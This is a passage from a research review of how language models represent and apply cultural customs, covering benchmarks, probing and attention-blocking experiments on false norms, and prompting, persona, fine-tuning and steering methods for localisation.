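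CAPRI uses a program to check which unit the model used, so a strict judge can't be the cause. The Igbo study relied on one human grader, who was much stricter about cultural accuracy than an automated judge. But giving credit for partly correct explanations would change little, since over 90% of GPT-4o mini's explanations got no marks for accuracy.

CulShield's most serious problem is its leading questions. The researchers told GPT-4o to write requests that would pressure a model to ignore a taboo. One of the sample requests they gave it is from a smoker who asks how to get around Spain's smoking ban, and who clearly knows the rule already. Annotators also deleted questions that didn't make a model violate the taboo. Gemini's 87% is therefore a failure rate on questions selected for being difficult, and the rate for everyday requests could be much lower.

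The Persian scenarios may also encourage models to answer yes, since each asks whether people followed tradition. But CAPRI found a gap when it asked for the temperature in a picture, a question that doesn't push a model towards the wrong unit.

A model that helps with a request that goes against a local custom hasn't necessarily failed to apply what it knows, because the user may not want the custom followed. Someone who asks for a green hat may know what it means and be planning a joke with an old friend. Others may be writing fiction. One of the sample requests in CulShield is for a short story about two people smoking in a Spanish café. CAPRI largely avoids this problem because its prompts ask for an answer that suits the user's background, and few people would object to getting a temperature in the units they grew up with.

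For customs that people may reasonably reject, a better test would include evidence of what the user wants. *CCBENCH* includes conversations in which users show by their behaviour whether they follow or avoid a norm, without naming their culture. Researchers can then distinguish a model that overlooks a custom from one that leaves it out because the user doesn't follow it.

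## Why does a known custom fail to decide the answer?

A model that recommends opening the present in Jakarta may never have learned the Indonesian custom. Or it may have learned the custom but based its answer on something else in the prompt, in which case more information about Indonesia would help little. Most tests can't distinguish these cases because they score only the final answer.

CultureLens, the source of the birthday scene, was built to separate them. Arif and colleagues kept each of its 9,261 scenes fixed and varied the rest of the prompt, which could name the country, state a relevant value, state the documented norm, or state the opposite of the norm (for the birthday scene, that hosts open gifts immediately). They tested three models, with 8, 12 and 27 billion weights. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, but their weights are public, so researchers can also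 inspect and alter what happens inside them.

The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the documented norm, first when the model chose between two options and then when it wrote its own advice.

| What the prompt adds | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
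| Value | 81.6 / 64.3 | 94.1 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 75.1 |
| True norm | 85.6 / 76.0 | 97.8 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 82.4 |
| Country and value | 85.4 / 75.9 | 93.5 / 77.8 | 95.5 / 88.8 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
| All three together | 94.7 / 93.2 | 98.9 / 91.8 | 99.5 / 98.1 |
| Country and contradictory norm | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

(The rows with a value cover only the 3,495 scenes that have one, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.)

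### What a country, a value and a norm each add

Naming the country improved models' open-ended answers more than their multiple-choice answers, but a large gap remained between the two. Even when a model picked the right option, its open-ended answer to the same scene followed the norm only 65% to 81% of the time.

Many of the other free answers were incomplete. Arif and colleagues read 60 that the grading models had marked as partially aligned. In 36, the advice suited the country but left out the behaviour in question, and in 14 that behaviour was one of several suggestions. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks. The answer lost marks because the documented norm is that free time revolves around family, though many Hungarians would probably find nothing wrong with it.

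A value indicates which aspect of the situation matters. When the prompt included the value, Gemma's answer about a Hungarian weekend put visiting family first. Across the scenes that have a value, adding it to a prompt that named the country raised the share of aligned free answers by 8 to 13 percentage points. A language model wrote the value sentences from the norms, so some of them may reveal the answer. But the gain was still 7 to 11 points where the value sentence and the norm shared no content words.

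The models often rejected a true norm unless the prompt named the country, even though a norm states the behaviour itself. When told only that people point with their chins, Gemma answered that this was a trick question and that the statement was false. It answered correctly once the prompt set the scene in Samoa. For true norms from outside the English-speaking countries that differed from the models' default advice, the models' answers followed 61% to 67% when the prompt did not name the country and 88% to 92% when it did. If people describe a custom of their own without saying where they live, a model may therefore tell them they are wrong.

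### False statements about local custom

False statements about a named country also mislead models. Here, "false" means contradicting the Cultural Atlas, the benchmark's only reference work. When the prompt included such a statement, only 16% to 43% of free answers followed the documented norm, fewer than when the prompt gave no cultural information. Given only the country, Llama answered that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden. When the prompt stated the opposite, Llama answered that declining is impolite.

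The wording around the statement strongly affected the answers. Arif and colleagues kept the false norm the same and varied only its source, its position or the user's attitude to it. The table shows the percentage of answers that still followed the documented norm.

| How the prompt presents the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
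| As a plain statement | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| As something the user heard from someone | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Before the country, not after it | 38.8 | 43.5 | 80.5 |
| With a sentence after it in which the user doubts it | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Qwen's advantage disappeared when the norm appeared to come from a reliable source. This is a problem for systems that retrieve documents before answering, because an outdated travel guide would also look reliable, and the model would be less likely to reject what it says.

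The results for doubt are harder to interpret. Qwen followed the documented norm in 91% of answers when the user doubted a false norm, but in only about 75% when the prompt named the country and stated no norm. The doubted statement may have pointed the model to the behaviour at issue and suggested that the opposite was true. The researchers didn't try the same wordings with true norms, so a user's doubt might make models abandon those just as readily.

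Following the statement isn't always a mistake, because the prompt presents it as a fact about the scene and a model could reasonably accept it as a premise. Qwen often seemed to do this. In 12 of 15 sampled answers that followed a false norm, it attributed the norm to the prompt, and in five it also mentioned the usual practice. Llama more often presented the false norm as the country's real custom, which is worse for a user who wants to learn about the country.

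Llama and Gemma hardly distinguished true norms from false ones. When a norm conflicted with the answer they would otherwise have given, both models adopted it about 85% of the time if it was true. If it was false, Llama still adopted it 74% of the time and Gemma 77%. Their scores of over 90% when given the country and the true norm are therefore mostly evidence that they follow the prompt. Qwen distinguished them more, adopting 85% of the conflicting norms that were true and 49% of those that were false.

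### A default close to the United States

To see why the country's name helps some users more than others, Arif and colleagues examined the models' hidden states. A model processes text in a series of layers (32 in Llama, 48 in Gemma and 64 in Qwen). Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or word fragment. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, with and without the country's name. They divided the size of the change by the size of the original state, so a result of 0.4 means that the change was 40% as large as the original state.

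In all three models, naming the United States changed the internal state less than naming any of the other 74 countries. The change was 52% to 73% as large as the average for countries outside the English-speaking group. With no country named, the models were already close to the state that naming the United States produces.

The free answers fit this reading. Naming a country improved alignment more when it moved the state further, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. With no country named, answers for the five English-speaking countries were aligned 22 to 26 points more often than answers for the rest, and naming the country reduced this lead to 7 to 9 points. But the default isn't equally close to all five. In Gemma, there were 30 countries whose names moved the state less than New Zealand's did.

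*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result using a different method. It used sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite a model's hidden state as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as olive oil or Chinese place names. The researchers built a profile for each of 22 countries by averaging the features that were active in statements about it, then compared these profiles with the models' replies to creative-writing prompts that named no country. About 33% of replies were closest to the American profile and 27% to the British one. If the replies had been spread evenly across the 22 profiles, these two would have accounted for about 9% between them.

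### Predicting the answer before the first word

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden state. Arif and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model would resist a false norm, meaning that it would still answer according to the documented norm. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a resisting answer above a non-resisting one from the same country, so guessing would score 0.5.

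| What the probe could use | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words of the prompt | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| The state after the country, with no norm | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| The state after the false norm, with no country | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| The state after the country and the false norm | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Much of the outcome can therefore be predicted before the model writes anything. Most of the improvement over predictions from the prompt's words came from how the model had processed the false norm, and knowing the country added only 0.05 to 0.07. If the models carefully checked the statement against what they know about the country, the country would probably matter more.

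The probe might have detected only whether the model could identify the custom, since a model that can't identify it has no basis for an objection. To test this, the researchers scored the probe only on scenes the model had answered correctly from the country alone. The results hardly changed (0.78, 0.83 and 0.92).

### Blocking the false statement

Predicting an answer doesn't show what caused it, so the researchers next intervened in the models. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers switched off attention from the answer to the false norm in some or all layers, and left attention to the rest of the prompt intact.

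The norm affected the answer mainly through layers 12 to 15 in Llama and layers 18 to 23 in Gemma. Blocking it only in those layers achieved 73% (Llama) and 86% (Gemma) of the effect of blocking it in every layer. Blocking it in an equally wide band of later layers changed almost nothing, as did blocking an equally long piece of the scene's description in every layer. Eight of the 128 attention units in Llama's band accounted for nearly the whole effect, while the eight most influential units in Gemma accounted for about a fifth of it.

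The next table shows the percentage of answers that followed the documented norm despite the false statement. It separates scenes by whether the model had followed that norm when the prompt named only the country.

| | Llama, answered correctly before | Llama, answered wrongly before | Gemma, answered correctly before | Gemma, answered wrongly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 25.5 | 7.3 | 17.6 | 7.0 |
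| Blocked in the narrow band | 66.0 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Blocked in every layer | 88.9 | 13.9 | 85.7 | 25.8 |

Blocking restored most of the answers that the models had originally got right but corrected few of the others, so the false statement had overridden the models' knowledge without removing it.

Most of Qwen's layers don't use a kind of attention that can be blocked this way, so the researchers instead replaced the hidden states of the norm's words with an average of the hidden states from the scene's description. Accuracy on scenes Qwen had previously got right rose from 53% to 93%.

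The knowledge predictably survived, since a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. The localised influence of the false norm is more informative. The models also took in true norms at the same depth as false ones, which suggests that they had no separate step for checking whether a statement fits the country.

Some of these answers also may not reflect knowledge of a particular country. A model may follow the documented norm in a scene set in Sweden because it would give the same advice anywhere. A statistical analysis of the full benchmark partly addressed this problem. It controlled for whether the model answered correctly when no country was given, and a correct answer with the country given still more than tripled the odds of resisting the false norm.

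### Why finding information doesn't show that a model uses it

A model's hidden states contain traces of nearly everything in the prompt, and a probe can detect a trace that has no effect on the reply. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had a small Gemma model write 270 introductions to research articles, half as a British academic and half as a Chinese one. A probe identified the assigned nationality from the hidden states with 96.8% accuracy, but the full texts showed no significant differences between the nationalities in features such as hedging and sentence structure. The texts may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, but the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to what a reader would notice.

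In CultureLens, a single feature in Qwen predicted resistance to false norms with a score of at least 0.83. When Arif and colleagues switched it off for 200 prompts, the share of answers that resisted stayed at 46.2%. Switching it on raised the share only to 49.5%. The feature evidently had little influence on the behavior it predicted.

Removing features from a model and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence. In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) looked for features that were much more active for one of 14 cultures than for the others. When they removed the ten most active ones from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about culture fell from 0.57 to 0.31, not far above guessing. Removing ten random features made little difference. The model used these features to pick answers,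 but the researchers didn't test whether it also uses them when giving advice.

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) identified a set of neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, that contributed to answers about many cultures. The set made up less than 1% of all neurons. Facts and manners seem to depend on these neurons to different degrees. The table shows the effect of switching them off in Gemma 3 12B.

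| | Everyday facts (BLEnD) | Etiquette (NormAd) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2% | 58.5% |
| Cultural neurons off | 37.9% | 52.0% |
| Same number of random neurons off | 63.6% | 57.6% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 33.3% |

On factual questions, the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, but on etiquette it lost only about a quarter. Part of this difference is expected, because the researchers had selected the neurons using other BLEnD questions. They also looked for neurons specific to one country. Switching off those for Mexico mainly harmed answers to factual questions about Mexico, followed by Spain, but the pattern was less clear for etiquette. Where culture neurons are found still depends on the method. Yamamoto and colleagues found them mostly in the lower and middle layers and couldn't reproduce an earlier study's finding that they were in the upper layers.

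*CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) followed questions through a model's layers by training a second model to describe the hidden states in words. When a Llama model answered a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the descriptions mentioned Japanese snacks in layers 10 to 14 and Korean ones from layer 18. Models generally processed the topic first, then the culture, then the answer. For cultures with less coverage in the training data, the right culture tended to appear later, often after a neighbouring country or a default one. Because a language model writes the descriptions, they may contain plausible guesses, but from about the sixth layer they matched the first model's own explanations better than descriptions of unrelated states did.

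It is less clear whether a model has one representation of a culture or a separate one for each language. *Language over Content* (2025) found that the internal paths behind two answers overlapped more when the questions were in similar languages than when they concerned the same culture. But *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an adjustment to the hidden state that pushes replies towards a culture also works in other languages and on other tasks. Both findings could be true if most of the processing handles the language and a smaller part, shared across languages, handles the culture.

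### Training a model to resist false statements

If the problem is how models weigh a statement, teaching them more customs shouldn't solve it. Arif and colleagues tested this by training all three models on nearly 6,000 scenes from 67 countries. In the first version of the training, the prompts named only the country and the example answers followed the documented norm. The second version added prompts with values and true norms, and prompts with false norms, which the example answers corrected. The table gives the results for Llama.

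| What the prompt adds | Before training | Trained with the country only | Also trained to correct false norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| Country | 58.6 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| Country and true norm | 93.3 | 99.6 | 86.9 |
| Country and false norm | 17.3 | 5.7 | 85.4 |
| True norm, no country | 77.0 | 98.2 | 80.0 |
| False norm, no country | 28.3 | 10.5 | 80.4 |

(The figures are percentages of free answers that followed the documented norm. Rows that name a country cover new scenes from the countries used in training.)

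Training with the country alone made the model more likely to accept false norms. Training it to correct false norms raised the rate at which it resisted them to 85%. The same training raised the rate to 88% in Gemma and 92% in Qwen. Resistance was about as high for eight countries left out of the training, including Indonesia. But the models followed true norms 5 to 6 percentage points less often than before training.

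Llama seems to have learned mainly what sort of advice the Cultural Atlas favours, and less about individual countries than the rows with a country suggest. After the first kind of training, its score rose by 21.5 points when the prompt named no country, compared with about 10 points across all the test scenes when the prompt named the country.

After the second kind of training, Llama also handled about 80% of the true norms and about 80% of the false ones correctly without being told which country they described, so it must have relied partly on something other than knowledge of the country. A language model wrote the false norms as opposites of the documented ones, so they may sound less plausible or have recognisable wording. A real error in an old guidebook might be harder to detect.

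The training also led the models to treat departures from custom as errors even when a person wanted them. In a further test, someone in the scene asked for behaviour that departs from the local custom, such as a host who asks a guest to keep their shoes on. Llama recommended following the request in 74.9% of answers before training and in 25.6% after it was trained to correct false norms. Gemma did so in 83.7% of answers before this training and 36.0% after it, and Qwen in 84.1% and 21.0%.

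Adding examples of such requests to Llama's training raised the rate to 100%, and nearly all of these answers also mentioned the usual custom. But the model's resistance to false norms stated without naming a country fell from 80.4% to 66.6%. All the requests were genuine and similar in form, so the test doesn't show whether the model could recognise a false claim about a custom when it was phrased as a personal wish.

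## Which methods make a model represent a group better?

A developer who wants better advice about the Indonesian present can name Indonesia in the prompt or write the prompt in Indonesian. The developer can also have the model answer as many different simulated Indonesians and use a program to combine the answers. Other options are to train the model on cultural data, or to adjust its hidden states while it runs without changing its weights. Each method has raised at least one score, but most of the scores come from value surveys and tests of facts, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would tell the host to set the present aside. A method could also work only for the countries its developers tuned it on, or make a model's answers differ more between countries by caricaturing people.

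### Naming the country

Cultural prompting takes the least effort of these methods, and Luther and Brown tested it on eight models and six countries. Each model answered a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede 50 times with each country named and 50 times with none named. They converted the average answers into scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, then added up the differences from each country's published scores to get a total distance. A distance of 120 therefore means an average gap of 20 points per dimension.

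Seven of the eight models moved closer to the six countries overall. Among models that already resembled some country, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, with its summed distance falling 24%, from 1,037 to 792. Llama 3.1 moved away from five of the six countries. Added up across models, the distance fell 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but rose 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones.

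Even when a method helped, a large gap often remained. DeepSeek-V3's distance from China fell from 314 to 189, which is still more than 30 points per dimension.

Naming a country in the prompt can also make a model exaggerate. The answers from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied most from country to country, and Luther and Brown think that both varied too much. When models answered as Japanese people, their answers were surprisingly strict about following company rules and gave less importance to free time than the survey data suggest, which sounds like a stereotype of the Japanese office worker. Yet the models scored low on Hofstede's masculinity dimension, where Japan's real score is very high, and naming Japan in the prompt didn't change their scores.

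The distances are uncertain because they depend on a constant that Hofstede's formulas add to each dimension. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a preprint that used the same questionnaire, points out that the constants used for the published scores are unreported. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the midpoint of each dimension at 50. A different constant would raise or lower all of a model's scores on that dimension, and could turn some improvements into declines.

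How the prompt mentions the country also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared prompts that said the user lives in the country, asked the model to answer as someone from there, or asked it how people there would answer. The researchers gave 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but some of the changes didn't bring them closer to those of real people. A good score with one wording is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do with another, such as when a user simply mentions living in Jakarta.

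### Asking in the local language

Many users write in their country's language but never mention the country. Eriksson and colleagues found that using the language only modestly improved models' estimates of everyday norms. In studies of values and emotions, too, naming the country helped more than using its language.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) made the widest comparison in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the published version of the preprint on Hofstede's questionnaire. They asked ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer as someone from a particular country. Naming the country improved the match with people's answers more than using the local language did. Doing both was no better than naming the country in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

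Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming the country did, but less of the change was in the right direction. The preprint gives figures for individual questions, two of which appear below. Each figure is the standard deviation of the 11 countries' average answers divided by their mean, so a higher number means larger differences between countries.

| Question | People | Local language | Local language and country | English and country |
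|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is abortion justifiable? | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Is it important to know about science in daily life? | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

On abortion, the models showed compression with every prompt. On science, local-language prompts produced about twice as much variation as there is among people. Averaged over all the questions, the models varied about as much as people, which hides both errors. (The researchers ran these tests in late 2024 and April 2025, so newer models may do better.)

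Some replies were caricatures. Answering as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama 3.1 began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade". A survey test that scores only the number the model chose can miss stereotypes like these, which a reader would notice at once.

The language of a prompt was also a weak signal of country in a test of emotions. *CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 questions about how someone would feel in a situation, such as leaving a restaurant without tipping. At least five people in each of six countries chose an emotion, and the majority's choice counted as correct. In the examples that Belay and colleagues highlight, adding "You live in" and the country's name to a prompt in the local language raised accuracy by 1 point (GPT-4 in Spanish) to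 21 points (GPT-4 in Hindi).

English prompts that named the country often did better still. GPT-4 matched Ethiopians' answers 54% of the time in English and 29% in Amharic. One exception was the small model Ministral 8B, which matched Germans' answers 72% of the time in German and 58% in English. Even with the country named, GPT-4 sometimes predicted the same feeling for every country. For example, it predicted guilt about not tipping in all six countries, but most annotators in Germany and the United Arab Emirates felt nothing in particular.

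These tests all offer fixed options, but Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, studied written advice. They based 20 questions on real chatbot conversations about topics such as health, business and education, removed any cultural clues, and put the questions to five small and medium-sized models in six languages. They then translated the replies into English and asked another model which culture each one reflected. That model usually picked the culture associated with the reply's original language.

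Using the local language can change the advice a user gets, but doesn't necessarily improve it. The categories were as broad as "African" for Swahili, and a reply could count as Indian because it mentions an Indian institution, whether or not Indians would follow the advice. The replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also of lower quality than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese, so someone who writes in Swahili may get less useful advice even if it sounds more local. The grading model's language skills don't seem to explain the difference in quality, because English replies translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi replies translated into English.

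### Simulating many people instead of one

A prompt that asks for "a person from Ghana" encourages the model to simulate a single typical Ghanaian. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) instead used a sample of real survey respondents. They built a persona from each respondent's answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map, rewriting each answer as a sentence beginning with "You". The model answers a new question once for each persona, and a program averages the model's probabilities for each option.

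The wording of these sentences affects how much the model stereotypes. If a persona opposes homosexuality, a model may assume that the persona holds conservative views on everything else. Abels and colleagues therefore had the model that wrote the sentences word them to discourage such inferences, for example by adding that the person isn't necessarily conservative in other ways. Predictions were less accurate without this wording.

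Tests of the method covered 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, and used 35 other questions from the World Values Survey. Nine of the ten countries and territories lie at the edges of the cultural map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden. The tenth is the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, the personas predicted average answers better than the country's name or personas based on traits such as age and education did. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana.

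The personas contain Ghanaians' own answers, while a prompt with only the country's name contains none, so this result doesn't mean that the models had learned more about Ghana. Several test questions also resemble the survey questions used to build the personas. For example, a model told how important God is to someone can make a good guess about how often that person attends religious services. Adding the person's nationality to a persona made only a modest difference, which suggests that most of the useful information came from the survey answers.

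With personas alone, predictions varied more than with a country prompt but still much less than people's real answers, because a model tends to put nearly all its probability on one option. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature setting, which spreads probability more evenly over the options. On an ordered scale, however, this also pulls the average towards the middle, so a country with strong views looks moderate.

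Abels and colleagues correct for this with a second adjustment:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

Here p is the option's original probability, r is its number on the scale and T is the temperature. The program sets β to keep the average answer unchanged, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The following invented example uses a four-point scale and a temperature of 3.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
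|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 10% | 85% | 4% | 1% | 1.96 | 0.42 |
| Higher temperature only | 24% | 48% | 17% | 11% | 2.16 | 0.91 |
| Higher temperature, average restored | 31% | 49% | 14% | 7% | 1.96 | 0.84 |

The researchers chose the temperature for each question using people's answers to all the other questions. The spread of the adjusted predictions was much closer to that of real answers, and the averages were no less accurate. But the researchers measured spread by variance, which can be the same for a country divided into two camps and one whose people hold every view on the scale.

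Because this method needs no training, a developer could apply it to any group that a survey covers, including an ethnic group if the survey records ethnicity. Abels and colleagues tested it only on national and territorial populations, and they caution that accurate totals don't imply accurate predictions for individuals.

The method is further from predicting everyday actions, because only three of the 35 questions ask what people do or have done, and these concern religious services, boycotts and demonstrations. Yao and colleagues also found that people's general values hardly predicted their priorities in concrete situations, so ten answers about God, trust and national pride are a weak basis for predicting what someone does with a gift.

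### Training on cultural data

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts without a special prompt for every question. CultureLLM, from early 2024, was one of the first attempts to train a model on data about particular cultures. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* that such data are scarce for the groups that models represent worst. Their method, CultureSPA, has the model generate its own training data.

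The researchers started with 260 questions from the World Values Survey and had Llama 3 8B write about 13,000 similar ones. The model answered each question with no country named, then again as a person from each of 18 countries. Whenever naming the country changed the answer, the researchers kept the new answer as a training example, about 62,000 in total. They then trained the model on these examples and scored how closely its answers to the original 260 questions matched the majority's answer in each country, with 100 being a perfect match.

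| What the prompt contains | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 66.22 | 67.29 |
| The country and a request to consider how its culture relates to others | 67.50 | 67.77 |
| Both of these and five real survey answers from the country | 67.66 | 69.11 |

The gains were small. With the simplest prompt, training helped slightly less than asking the untrained model to compare cultures. A second version of the training used answers produced with the comparison prompt and reached 68.01. In the first version, the score for Nigeria rose from 60.5 to 62.8, but Ethiopia's fell from 61.9 to 60.5. Accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from 79.3% to 77.9%.

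Training a model on answers it generated for Nigerians could reinforce stereotypes, since no Nigerian checked them. Xu and colleagues' comparisons provide some evidence against this. When they trained the model only on answers that stayed the same after they named the country, it matched Asian and African countries less well. Training on the answers that changed gave the best results and brought the pattern of similarities between countries closer to the real one. The changes therefore contained some accurate information on average, though they may still have exaggerated particular traits.

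The study doesn't show whether the method generalises. It used the same 18 countries for training and testing, and the model had written its training questions from the test questions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test open conversation.

In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) changed the model's structure as well as its weights. They added components to Qwen3-32B that separate what a text asks for from two kinds of cultural information: explicit terms, such as idioms and forms of address, and implicit signals, such as tone and formality. During training, the system learns to group texts from the same culture. When it answers, it estimates which culture its answer reflects and revises the answer if that culture doesn't match the one it detected in the input.

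CALM scored 89.1 at telling true statements about customs from false ones, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 93.1. This score, called F1, falls when a system misses true statements or accepts false ones. CALM did better than GPT-4 at judging whether people in five English-speaking countries would consider a post hateful, with an average accuracy of 83.7% against 78.2%. The other two tasks were classifying values and detecting stereotypes. A system that does well on all four may be good at recognising culture in a text, but none of the tasks requires it to say what someone would do.

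It is also hard to tell how much CALM's new components contributed. On the statements about customs, the researchers compared CALM with GPT-4 and much older open models, but not with an ordinary Qwen3-32B trained on the same data. Removing the component that combines the cultural signals lowered the score to 80.1, so that component matters within the system. The same design scored only 76.8 when built on the smaller Qwen3-8B, so model size matters too, although the researchers claim that the design is the true source of the gains.

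The earlier experiments with training against taboos and false norms came closer to testing actions, because researchers graded the advice that models wrote. The false-norm training also worked for countries outside the training data.

### Adjusting hidden states

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states while it processes a prompt, without changing its weights. Researchers record the hidden states for pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a traditional and a secular decision in the same situation. The average difference between the hidden states in each pair is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden states pushes the model towards one side of the contrast, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the other.

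Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tested this on three small models and four countries: Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They turned the ten topics behind the cultural map into 600 dilemmas and used half of them for testing. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days that employees choose, and the model supports or opposes the plan. The probabilities the model assigns to the two options determine its position on the map.

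The steering vectors represent only the directions from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression, with no information about any particular country. The researchers adjusted the vectors' strength to bring the model close to each country's survey position. In principle, the same vectors could work for a country outside the study if someone has surveyed its people.

Steering worked best when combined with a prompt that described the country's typical survey answers. On average, this combination brought all three models closer to the four countries' positions than either method did alone. But the comparison favours the combination, because the prompt and the target position come from the same survey.

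Steering also had unwanted effects. When the researchers pushed a model along one axis of the map, it moved 0.72 to 0.81 times as far along the other. Adding the prompt reduced this to between 0.53 and 0.74. Part of this link exists in the real world, since the two axes have a correlation of 0.47 across countries. But a model that always moves along both axes will misrepresent a society that combines secular views with a strong emphasis on security. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge also fell with one version of steering plus the prompt, from 60.8% to 53.0% for Gemma and from 73.4% to 70.4% for Qwen.

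Responding to a dilemma requires a decision, so it is closer to everyday action than answering a questionnaire. However, the correct position still comes from survey answers. Only 65 people, all Vietnamese, responded to the dilemmas, and their survey answers were significantly related to their choices on six of the ten topics. On the other four, a model could reach Vietnam's position on the map without choosing as Vietnamese people do.

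A single vector may also be too crude for a whole country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) compares its own method with one fixed vector per country, and suggests that the fixed vector was a poor fit for a target with six attributes. *YaPO* (2026) instead learns its vectors through training and tests them on 15 cultural contexts, including cultures that share a language. It reports more stable training and better cultural alignment than with ordinary vectors.

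Steering can raise a model's score without changing the judgement the score is supposed to measure. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about whether a behaviour in a given setting is taboo (option A), normal (B) or expected (C). With these labels, steering four models towards the intended answer had an effect of 4.63 on their scale. They then kept the vectors but relabelled the options, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. The vectors still pushed the models towards the letters that had originally marked the intended answers, with an effect of 3.00, but the effect on the intended meaning was −0.33. The problem depends on the data, because on another collection of social norms, steering shifted answers towards the intended meaning more than towards the original letters.

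Dang and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because they built their vectors from the text of the options, without letters, and assigned the letters at random during testing. But they measured only the probabilities of the letters A and B, and Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores and free replies can lead to different conclusions about what steering does. A model steered towards a country's values might therefore still give a host there the same advice as it did before steering.

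## When is the typical local choice wrong for a particular person?

Suppose that 60 of every 100 hosts in a country set a birthday present aside and 40 open it in front of the guest. A model that always recommends the majority choice would advise all 100 to set the present aside, which is not what 40 of them would have done. If those 40 follow the advice, the country's practice becomes more uniform.

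Varying the advice at random wouldn't help. A model that recommended waiting in 60% of its replies would reproduce the national split perfectly, but it would match a host's own choice only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So a model can score perfectly on matching a country's distribution of answers and still give individuals worse advice than a model that always gives the majority's answer, which would match 60% of the time. To do better than 60%, a model needs information about the host.

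The host's ethnic group could be useful information. In this invented example, the same country has two groups with different habits.

| | Share of population | Set the present aside | Open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Smaller group | 25% | 15% | 85% |
| Whole country | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The national majority's choice suits 75% of the larger group but only 15% of the smaller one. A model given each host's group could match 77.5% of all hosts, but it would still be wrong for the other 22.5%, who choose differently from most of their own group.

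Hardly anyone is typical in every respect. If 80% of people follow each of ten unrelated customs, only about 11% follow all ten.

### How much do people in one country differ?

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies of four of Hofstede's value dimensions. Differences between 32 countries and regions accounted for about 16% to 21% of the variation in these values, and the rest was among people within the same country or region.

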